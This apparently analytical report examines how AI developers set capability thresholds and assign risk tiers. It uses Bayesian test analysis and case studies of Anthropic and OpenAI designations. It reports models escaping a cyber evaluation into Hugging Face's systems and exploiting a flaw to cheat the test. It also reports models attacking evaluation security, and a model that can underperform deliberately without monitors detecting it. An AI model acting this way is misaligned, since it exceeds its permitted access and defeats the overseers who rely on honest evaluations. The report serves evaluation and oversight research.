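The developer needs a record of what the number was meant to prevent to know which calculation applies. Such records often lack detail. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on how well they define the risk the company will tolerate, and all twelve scored below 25%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that many industry thresholds for cyberattacks rely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence about real attacks.

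The worry is more plausible when a framework is old, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of OpenAI's dates back to 2023. But the objection applies to scores, not to thresholds written in words. OpenAI's Critical threshold is met if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, which means the same thing under any test. If experts watch a model do this, the developer can't reply that it set the threshold with a weaker test in mind.

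### Testing like the attacker

If a test is supposed to show what attackers can do, the testers should have roughly the attackers' resources. OpenAI aims for this in its tests, and its framework says elicitation "should be tailored depending on the level of expected access". In the formulas, this means trying to make $g_t$ equal to $g_u$, so that $m$ equals $a$.

Both tests in the example miss this target. The old result is 3 points below what attackers can do, and the new one is 9 points above it. Once better tools spread, however, the new result is only 2 points too high. The new test is therefore quite a good forecast of what attackers will be able to do later, which a developer needs if it plans to offer the model for a year. This is a reason to aim at the high end of what attackers might manage, as OpenAI does, and to accept that the result will be somewhat too high on the day of release.

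How much effort is too much in a test depends on the attacker the threshold describes. Jackson and colleagues quote a threshold from the AI company Magic, which is met when a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A test that spends a few dollars on tokens per task is weak evidence of what that student could do. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the student could afford almost 6,000 such runs. The attacker in *FUSE* is much weaker, with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, no laboratory, and access to the model only through a commercial service. A dangerous answer obtained after a developer's specialists had retrained the model for weeks would reveal little about what this person could do, unless the weights became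 public and someone else did the retraining.

Companies vary in how well they explain how their tests match what attackers could do. On this criterion, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five of the twelve companies zero. The scores cover only what the companies have written down, so a company with a zero may test more carefully than its framework suggests. But when that company reports a higher test result, outsiders can't tell whether its testers have caught up with attackers or gone far beyond them.

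A developer can report both quantities. It could run one test with the resources the attacker would have in the threat scenario and another with everything its own staff can think of. In the example, the first would give about 55 and the second 64. The people who choose the tier would then know that the present danger is below the threshold, that the model's potential is above it, and that they need to estimate how quickly attackers will close a gap of at least 9 points.

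### When the model itself is the danger

This changes if the developer fears that the model will do harm without anyone asking it to. The model then works with whatever tools, computing time and permissions the developer has provided, which may be the best available anywhere, and no outside attacker has to get past refusals or build a scaffold. If the model runs with the same set-up that the testers used, $g_u$ equals $g_t$ and the accessible capability in the example is 64, even though outside attackers can reach only 55. The model then needs the stricter controls on internal use straight away.

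A more thorough test can even increase this risk while it is running, because the testers remove safeguards and supply better tools. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, moved from system to system, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. During the test, the abilities the testers could draw out of the models were practically the same as those the models could use on the outside world.

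On the other hand, a high score is weaker evidence of intent here than for misuse. A developer can assume that some of the world's billions of people would like to break into a power company, but not that the model would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, points out that showing a system can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt it. If a new test raises the score from 52 to 64 and the model's inclinations are unchanged, the developer has learned how much damage a lapse could do, but not how likely a lapse is. It needs tests of behaviour for that, and the Hugging Face incident is evidence of that kind.

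If a model deliberately underperforms, $a$ might be well above $m$ even with identical tools, because the model itself causes part of $g_t$ and could close that part whenever it stopped holding back. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer can respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance or by using a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. A developer that uses such a bound is already treating the model as more capable than the test showed, so the tier need not change if a later test confirms the higher figure.

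### What attackers could do anyway

Even an accurate figure for accessible capability is not a figure for harm, because some attackers could do the same damage without the model. The additional danger is the marginal risk. For each kind of attacker $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of attempts in a year, $p_i$ the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, $q_i$ the chance with the tools the attacker already has, and $h_i$ the harm from a success. The expected additional harm is

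$$\Delta R = \sum_i n_i\,(p_i - q_i)\,h_i.$$

A better test changes the developer's estimate of $p_i$ and nothing else in the formula. Suppose novices make 200 attempts a year, and the model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. That adds 1.8 successful attacks. Suppose states make 10 attempts, and the model raises their chance from 60% to 62%. That adds only 0.2, although the states do far better with the model than the novices do. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out another effect: a model that makes attacks cheap will probably increase the number of attempts as well.)

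CSIS compares the attacker's position to a ladder. Money, expertise, equipment and access are rungs the attacker already has, and what matters is whether the model supplies the missing ones. This complicates matching testers to attackers, because the people best at using a model, such as a state's hacking unit, often need it least, while the novice who would gain most from it may be bad at using it. A test by the developer's best staff resembles the state's use of the model more than the novice's. Its higher score may therefore apply to the group for whom $p_i - q_i$ is small, at least until someone packages the technique for novices.

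In biology, AI had a large effect on a written task but no significant effect in a laboratory trial. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with the model would have. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage process. The trial was too small to exclude a modest effect, and later models may do better. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a jump in protocol scores means an equal jump in the number of people who could make a weapon.

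Test results can also understate the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the main gaps in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons concern how to estimate risk from demonstrated capabilities. Evaluations usually test one tool at a time, while a real attacker might combine several AI systems. The report concludes that it is unclear whether these evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

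Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose three models come out one after another, and each adds 4 points to what an attacker can do. The third adds only 4 points compared with the second, but 12 compared with the world before any of them existed. OpenAI keeps the baseline fixed in its threshold for biological weapons by comparing models with the tools of 2021. If a better test shows that an old model was stronger than anyone thought, a comparison with this baseline includes the whole difference.

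OpenAI does let other developers' releases affect how strong its safeguards must be. If it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta goes further and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. The blogger thezvi makes a more basic objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats. An ability that only makes an existing danger more common may fail OpenAI's "net new" criterion. If OpenAI doesn't track the danger,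 a more sensitive test of that ability can't move the model into another tier.

### What safeguards already prevent

Safeguards reduce $p_i$ without making the model less capable. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after placing it in the Critical tier, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. A model can thus move into a stricter tier and become harder to misuse in the same week. OpenAI therefore assesses the remaining risk separately, after deciding on the capability level, and looks at how well the safeguards work in the planned release.

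It is safer to choose the tier from what the model can do with its safeguards off, as OpenAI tries to do, and then judge the risk with them on. If the tier were based on the 55 that attackers can reach despite refusals and monitoring, instead of the model's 64, the model would stay in the lower tier because of its safeguards. But the lower tier wouldn't require the developer to keep them.

This also makes a higher tier less disruptive than it sounds. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and to need few new ones for most releases. If the developer in the example already meets the stricter tier's standard for protecting the model, moving it up changes a label and an obligation, and users may not notice. If it doesn't, the new score has revealed an existing weakness. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, uncertainty about what a system can do may weaken control over it even if its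 capabilities haven't increased.

### What months of quiet use can show

Months of use without known harm seem to be the best evidence that a model's old tier was adequate, but the strength of that evidence depends on how rare the harm is. If harmful events happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per month, the chance of seeing none in $n$ months is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which is above 5% when $\lambda$ is below about $3/n$. Six months without harm are therefore compatible with a rate of one event every two months. That may be reassuring about misuse that people expected to see daily, but it is almost no evidence about attacks that kill thousands of people, where even one in ten years would be terrible. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate that high would take about thirty years without an attack.

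The calculation also assumes that the events would be detected. If investigators detect only half of them, the true rate could be twice as high for the same record. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month. The other case, reported in November, was a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic investigated both. Without access to logs of the model's activity, the victims might have seen only an ordinary break-in, and the model's safety record would have looked clean.

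Quiet months are more informative if the developer can see that capable people have tried to misuse the model and failed, but this is evidence about $a$ and hardly any about $c$. OpenAI accepts that experience from past releases is important for existing risks, but adds that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". In the example, attackers could reach 55 during all the quiet months, so those months don't test what will happen at 62.

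## How much should a more sensitive test change what we believe?

A negative test result is like a quiet month. How far it should reassure a developer depends on how likely it would have been if the model were dangerous. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model is above the threshold, $s$ the test's sensitivity and $f$ its specificity. After the test, the probability is

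$$P(\text{above}\mid +)=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)(1-f)} \quad\text{or}\quad P(\text{above}\mid -)=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)f},$$

depending on whether the result was positive or negative.

Suppose 20 of 100 models are above the threshold, so the prior probability that any one of them is above it is 20%. An old test has sensitivity 0.5 and specificity 0.95. A new one has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, so it misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones.

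| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, positive result | 10 | 18 |
| Above the threshold, negative result | 10 | 2 |
| Below the threshold, positive result | 4 | 16 |
| Below the threshold, negative result | 76 | 64 |
| Probability of being above after a positive | 71% | 53% |
| Probability of being above after a negative | 11.6% | 3% |

A negative on the old test only reduces the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 11.6%, because the test misses half of the dangerous models. A negative on the new test reduces it to 3%. But a positive on the new test is weaker evidence than one on the old test, because the new test is less specific and almost half of the models it flags are harmless. If the developer had raised the sensitivity to 0.9 and kept the specificity at 0.95, a positive would have raised the probability to 82%.

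These figures assume that the developer uses only one of the tests. The disputed case is a model that was negative on the old test and is now positive on the new one, and the probability that it is dangerous depends on how the tests overlap. If the new test flags every model that the old one flags, it adds 8 of the 10 dangerous models that the old test missed, along with 12 harmless ones, so the probability is 8 in 20, or 40%. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, it is 37%. Either way, the new result more than triples the old estimate of 11.6%, but the model is still probably below the threshold.

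### What the errors cost

A 40% chance may still be ample reason to move the model, because the two possible mistakes don't cost the same. Let $K$ be the cost of applying stricter safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, and $H$ the harm that they would avert if the model is above the threshold. The stricter tier has an expected cost of $(1-p)K$ in needless safeguards, and the lower tier has an expected cost of $pH$ in harm. The stricter tier is therefore the better choice when

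$$p > \frac{K}{K+H}.$$

If $H$ is 20 times $K$, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. After a negative result on the old test, the probability that the model is dangerous is 11.6%, so the model still belongs in the stricter tier. A negative result on the new test leaves a probability of 3%, which is below the cut-off. If a model tests negative on the old test but positive on the new one, the probability is far above the cut-off. A precautionary designation follows the same logic, since it doesn't require the model to be probably dangerous.

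The prior of 20% was already above the cut-off, so a developer with no test should have chosen the stricter tier, and neither result of the old test could have changed that. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that a test is useful to doctors only if its result is likely to influence what they do. In this example, following the old test is worse than ignoring it. Putting all 100 models in the stricter tier costs $80K, while following the old test costs $204K, including $20K for each of the 10 missed models. Following the new test costs $56K.

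The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes their 1980 version, which adds investigating further as a third option between doing nothing and treating at once. With the losses given above, and none from testing itself, the old test can change the decision only if the prior lies between about 0.5% and 8.7%. For the new test, the range is about 1.1% to 28.6%, which includes the 20% prior in the example.

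Estimating $H$ is harder than applying the formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm, and proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks. It acknowledges important uncertainties in the numbers, and has even less data for biological weapons. Still, people can disagree somewhat about $H$ and reach the same conclusions in the example. A negative result on the old test is not enough to keep the model out of the stricter tier if $H$ is more than 7.6 times $K$, while a negative result on the new test is enough if $H$ is less than 32 times $K$. Someone who expects the stricter safeguards to prevent thousands of deaths may put the ratio well above 32, and would then want the stricter tier even after a negative result on the new test.

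The example also simplifies by treating results as either positive or negative, assuming that everyone agrees on the prior, and giving each test the same sensitivity for every dangerous model. It measures safeguards and harm in the same units. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, $H$ halves and the cut-off rises to 9.1%, which is still below the 11.6% probability that the model is dangerous after a negative result on the old test.

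Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a subtler mistake, counting the same outcome twice. If a developer calls a model "dangerous" only when somebody will cause a disaster with it, $p$ already includes the chance of an attack, and the developer must not include that chance again when estimating $H$. A threshold based on ability avoids this, because the chance of an attack then belongs only in $H$.

### When a negative result is informative

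All of this depends on knowing the test's sensitivity and specificity, which developers seldom publish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why a negative result means little without them. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a procedure elicits the harmful output from a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A negative result then carries

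$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. In the terms used above, $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ is one minus the specificity. The new test's negative is worth 3 bits, and the old test's about 0.9.

If a test returns a positive for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a negative provides 3.17 bits of evidence and reduces the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If it returns a positive for 90% of both, its sensitivity is still 90%, but a negative provides no evidence because it is equally likely for either kind of model. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five independent negatives provide 2.92 bits in total, less than a single negative from the first test.

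Kaur's examples concern harmful outputs, which depend on a model's willingness as well as its ability, but the same calculation applies to capability tests and shows why adding test items can be an inefficient remedy. Suppose a dangerous model produces a harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output to provide as much evidence as one negative result from the procedure that flags dangerous models with probability 0.9 and acceptable ones with probability 0.1. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, and the dangerous model would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on them. If it produced harmful outputs on one prompt in 100, that chance would fall to 0.5%. Kaur therefore defends benchmarks for common harms but rejects them as proof that rare ones are absent.

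Testers can also overcount their evidence. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. Prompts written from the same template are not fully independent either. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were written from templates, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, they would provide about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts.

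To measure $q_1$, testers need a reference model that they know has the capability (a positive control). If their procedure fails to find the capability in that model, failing to find it in a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

A good reference model is hard to make. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a model's hidden ability is trivial to elicit, success shows that the ability was poorly hidden, not that the elicitation method is strong. The paper considers password-locked models, like those in the experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, too easy for this reason. But training a model to hide an ability may destroy that ability, leaving nothing to elicit. The researchers check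 for this by looking for the correct solution in the model's written reasoning.

Testing only a handful of reference models also leaves the sensitivity estimate very uncertain. If a test detects the capability in nine out of ten, the estimated sensitivity is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to nearly 1. At 0.56, a negative result on the new test would leave about a 12% probability that the model has the capability, no better than the old test. The estimate will also be too high if the reference models try their best but the new model recognises the test and holds back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluations that still work in this situation as a research priority.

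Kaur considers $q_0$ even harder to estimate, because testers must know how often the procedure gives a positive result for an acceptable model. Old, weak models are easy to find, but they may produce fewer false positives than a new model just below the threshold. If testers can only put an upper limit on $q_0$, they can use that limit to calculate the minimum strength of a negative result as evidence.

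### What a success or a failure proves

A negative result, even from a well-calibrated test, makes a dangerous capability less likely but doesn't rule it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success at a task sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but failure doesn't set an upper bound. A model that fails under one elicitation method might succeed under another, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method.

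One example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. At first the model exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first result was a correct lower bound on what the model could do, but it was far too low as an estimate.

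This seems to conflict with Bayes' rule, under which a model's failure on a test can be quite strong evidence that it lacks the capability. The disagreement is about whether anyone can know the test's sensitivity. For a familiar skill, testers can measure sensitivity on reference models, and a failure then lowers the probability of the capability by a calculable amount without ruling it out. For an ability that no model has yet shown, there is no reference model, so any figure for sensitivity is a guess. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is strongest in this second case. Mahran adds that anyone who argues that a model is safe based only on its behaviour must assume that the model is cooperating.

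Ruling out misuse requires less, because testers only need to set an upper limit on what attackers could get the model to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities. They think testers can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not states. The testers' advantage may also come from using private versions of the model, in which case the conclusion holds only as long as nobody steals the weights.

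A recorded success can also be wrong, even when the model hasn't cheated or seen the answers in training. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran 225 automated attacks on each of two models to make them produce harmful content. A language model acting as judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of those replies. The judge had often mistaken a neatly structured refusal for compliance. For GPT-4o, the judge's success rate was 60.9% and the human reader's was 45.8%. One person read each reply once, and two automated graders that scored every reply put Claude's rate at 4.9% and 11.6%, so the human reader's figure of zero is probably too precise. Even so, the judge overstated the success rate much more for Claude than for GPT-4o.

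In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues placed a very small model inside a system with hand-built tools for finding software flaws. The system found all nine flaws the researchers had planted. Without those tools, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. Most of the ability therefore came from the tools. A tester could check this by putting other weak models in the same system. If they also find all nine flaws, $q_0$ is high, and the result is weak evidence of what the original model can do.

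The same question arose in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak that involved asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If so, the demonstration set a lower bound on what the model could do, but was weak evidence that the model had added to the danger.

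One success does not show that a model will succeed reliably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users and permissions that determine what happens outside the test. A model that breaks into a simulated network once in 50 attempts has shown that it can. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether an attacker could make 50 attempts on a real network without being noticed.

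### How late a developer may notice a crossing

The worked example gave each test a single sensitivity, but a model far above a threshold is easier to detect than one just over it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build this into a model of testing over time. They place danger on a single scale and take the developer's estimate to be the highest level that any test has detected. If $r(u)$ is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level $u$, $y^*$ the threshold and $y_t$ the true level at time $t$, the chance that the developer has noticed the crossing is

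$$1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the true level rises by 1 per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Constant rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results, and give these chances of detection:

| Distance above the threshold | Detection rate 2 | Detection rate 0.5 |
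|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% |

On average, the developer notices the crossing after half a time step with the better tests and about 1.5 steps with the weaker ones. With the weaker tests, there is also a chance of just under 10% that the developer hasn't noticed by the top of the scale.

The results get much worse if the developer has few tests for the most dangerous abilities. When Bova and colleagues reduce the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never noticing that a model has crossed the threshold is about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, that chance exceeds 80% with either set of tests, because good tests below the threshold don't help a developer notice that a model has passed it.

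Weak tests also make the estimate of danger too low. With a constant detection rate $k$, the average shortfall approaches $1/k$, which is 2 points for the weaker tests and half a point for the better ones. A developer that switched to the better tests would see its estimate jump by about 1.5 points even though no model had changed, and could easily mistake this for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Bova and colleagues recognise that when danger appears to grow faster under new tests, the cause could be either better tests or faster progress, and they recommend extensive follow-up testing.

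One recommendation is that developers divide their effort between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe abilities. If a developer tests only near the current level, it will increasingly underestimate what its models can do. If it tests only around a distant threshold, it may not notice models approaching that threshold and may have no safeguards ready when they reach it.

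The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates from the real evaluations they examined. They also assume no false positives, so in their model a more sensitive test can only bring the estimate closer to the truth. In practice, it may also overestimate a model's capability, as the new test in the worked example does for 16 of the 80 harmless models.

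## On what evidence have developers moved models to stricter tiers?

Developers have usually moved a model into a stricter tier before they could show that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI did this as a precaution three times between May 2025 and February 2026. In September 2026, however, OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for automated research, based on a forecast rather than a test of any one model.

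### Three precautionary designations

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. It was concerned that the model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In one of its tests, participants wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored about 42%, and those who had Opus 4 instead scored about 63%.

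Anthropic placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections but concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need them. It had clearly ruled out the ASL-3 threshold for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, although it hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed it. Anthropic gave both models the same test, so a change of method can't explain the different protections. It was unsure what the scores meant for success in a laboratory.

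The ASL-3 protections included classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also added more than a hundred security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal. Some require two people to approve access, and others limit how fast data can leave the company's systems.

Later work did not settle how dangerous such models are. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic's own review of how its policy had worked by early 2026. Anthropic considered the ASL-3 safeguards a success, but found that the policy had not produced agreement about how risky particular models were, and that the risk remained especially unclear in biology. A precautionary designation may contribute to this uncertainty, because a developer that already has the safeguards in place has less reason to fund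 a study of whether it needs them.

In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, the company had announced that its models were approaching this threshold and described how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts. The safeguards for the agent included training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its conversations continuously, and acting against users who broke the rules.

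The agent differed from OpenAI's earlier models in both its tools and its training. Users could now ask one system to find papers, read them and run an analysis, so the capability available to them probably rose by more than the change in the underlying model would suggest. OpenAI's decision doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the training, and OpenAI didn't need to separate them to choose safeguards.

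The third case was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but acted because it couldn't rule it out. In this case the model had clearly changed, because OpenAI had for the first time trained a model directly to find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI combined safety training and automated monitoring with a programme that gave vetted security professionals wider access. It reports strengthening these safeguards with every launch since. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity instead of its text.

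In all three cases, the developer accepted safeguards that might be unnecessary in order to avoid a much worse mistake. Under the cost-of-error rule in the previous section, this is the right choice if the harm is large enough. But none of the developers had said beforehand what result would be enough to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Each case also involved assigning a new model to a tier, not moving one that was already in use.

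### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decision about Astra took just under four weeks. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, while still running benchmarks.

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as a precaution, more than three weeks before it decided that the model belonged in the Critical tier. It moved higher-risk work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption and protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use in which Astra acted as an agent, including training and evaluation, with automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning and could trigger an interruption of risky activity. OpenAI paused any internal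 work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. These measures included many of the controls that the Critical tier requires during development.

In August, OpenAI built a second test set because Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench might have come partly from its training data. The new set used 20 high-severity vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. On this set, Astra managed to run code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

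While working on this second set, Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in a chain of exploits. This is closer to what the Critical threshold describes than a high score on the benchmark is.

Experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack escaped the sandbox (the barrier meant to contain such code) and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

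On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The published evidence shows that Astra can do the kind of thing the threshold describes, but doesn't show that it meets every part of the definition. The threshold refers to "many" hardened, critical systems, while the announcement describes one browser, one operating system and the two flaws found in V8. The threshold also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts in these "expert-led" assessments steered it. OpenAI may have more evidence than it published, and probably couldn't publish everything for security reasons, but readers of the announcement still have to trust its judgement that these examples amount to "many".

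OpenAI's benchmark figures are also for Astra as available through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, not for the default product. Users in that programme have more access than most, so the figures probably overstate what an anonymous user could do.

### The safeguards around Astra

OpenAI prepared for two kinds of danger: malicious users and harmful actions that Astra might take on its own. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while Sol refused 59%. These figures don't include requests blocked by separate classifiers. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered higher-risk and at first gave only a small group of testers access to advanced cybersecurity work. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, an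 example of the harm needless safeguards can do.

The July break-in at Hugging Face influenced the protections against unrequested actions. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the incident, including some of Astra's, and it held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. The models could try to solve each task honestly or attack the surrounding security systems. Sol attacked them in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. These figures measure what the models tend to do, so they were relevant to whether OpenAI could safely release Astra, not to its tier.

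OpenAI reported on releasing Astra that the model controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected by the monitors. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra generally breaks rules more often. But if a later model of this kind scores low, monitoring its reasoning will give less assurance that it was trying, which will make its tier harder to decide.

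### How much came from a stronger model?

With Sol's scores on both the old and the new tests, OpenAI could work out how much of Astra's lead came from the model and how much from the testing. Write $S_{\text{old}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$ for a model's scores on the old and new tests. The total difference is then

$$S_{\text{new}}(\text{Astra})-S_{\text{old}}(\text{Sol})=\big[S_{\text{new}}(\text{Astra})-S_{\text{new}}(\text{Sol})\big]+\big[S_{\text{new}}(\text{Sol})-S_{\text{old}}(\text{Sol})\big].$$

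The first bracket is the effect of the stronger model, and the second is the effect of the better test. Suppose Sol scored 40 on the old tests and 50 on the new ones, and Astra scored 85 on the new ones. Of the 45 points between 40 and 85, the stronger model would account for 35 and the better test for 10. (These numbers are invented. The split can also come out differently if one starts from Astra's score on the old tests, since a new test may help one model more than the other.)

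The published evidence suggests that the first bracket is large. On the 20 recent vulnerabilities, Astra beat Sol while using far fewer tokens, so a bigger token budget can't explain its advantage. AISI's Zero Energy results support the same conclusion, but AISI published them three months after OpenAI's decision, so they can help check that decision but weren't a reason for it.

OpenAI wrote in August that it had evaluated Sol for frontier cyber capabilities and assessed it as High. It did not say in that announcement or the September one whether experts had led Sol through attacks on the same hardened browser and operating system. The comparison with Sol therefore covers the new benchmark but not the tests that most resemble the threshold. Sol may have failed those tests or never been given them.

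This matters in practice because the models that used an unknown flaw in the Hugging Face incident were OpenAI models other than Astra. The intrusion shows that models could do at least part of what the Critical threshold describes before Astra. It doesn't show that a model can break into many hardened systems, and the company that the models reached may not have been an especially hard target. The obvious way to check is to give Sol the expert-led tests.

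Deeper testing seems to have mattered most between 7 August and 1 September. At the start of that period, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and by the end it had complete attack chains. It had restricted much of its work on Astra during those weeks, and it reports new evidence but no new version of the model. However, it was still developing Astra and hasn't published how much the model changed. The extra testing also confirmed a precautionary judgement rather than overturning a finding that Astra was below the threshold.

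### When tests become too easy

A test can no longer help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold when models get nearly everything right. By the spring of 2026, this had happened to Anthropic's tests for automated research. Anthropic described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's summary of the company's reasoning in *Autonomy Threat Models*, the model beat the best human result on every automated research task, so the tasks could no longer distinguish a model that was just good enough from one far beyond it. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

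Anthropic had to rely on other evidence for that conclusion. In an internal survey, only one of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The others pointed to weaknesses in handling vague tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. After using the model extensively, Anthropic's staff also judged that it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. The conclusion may well have been right, but a survey of 18 people is a weak substitute for a test, especially if they disagree about what an entry-level researcher does.

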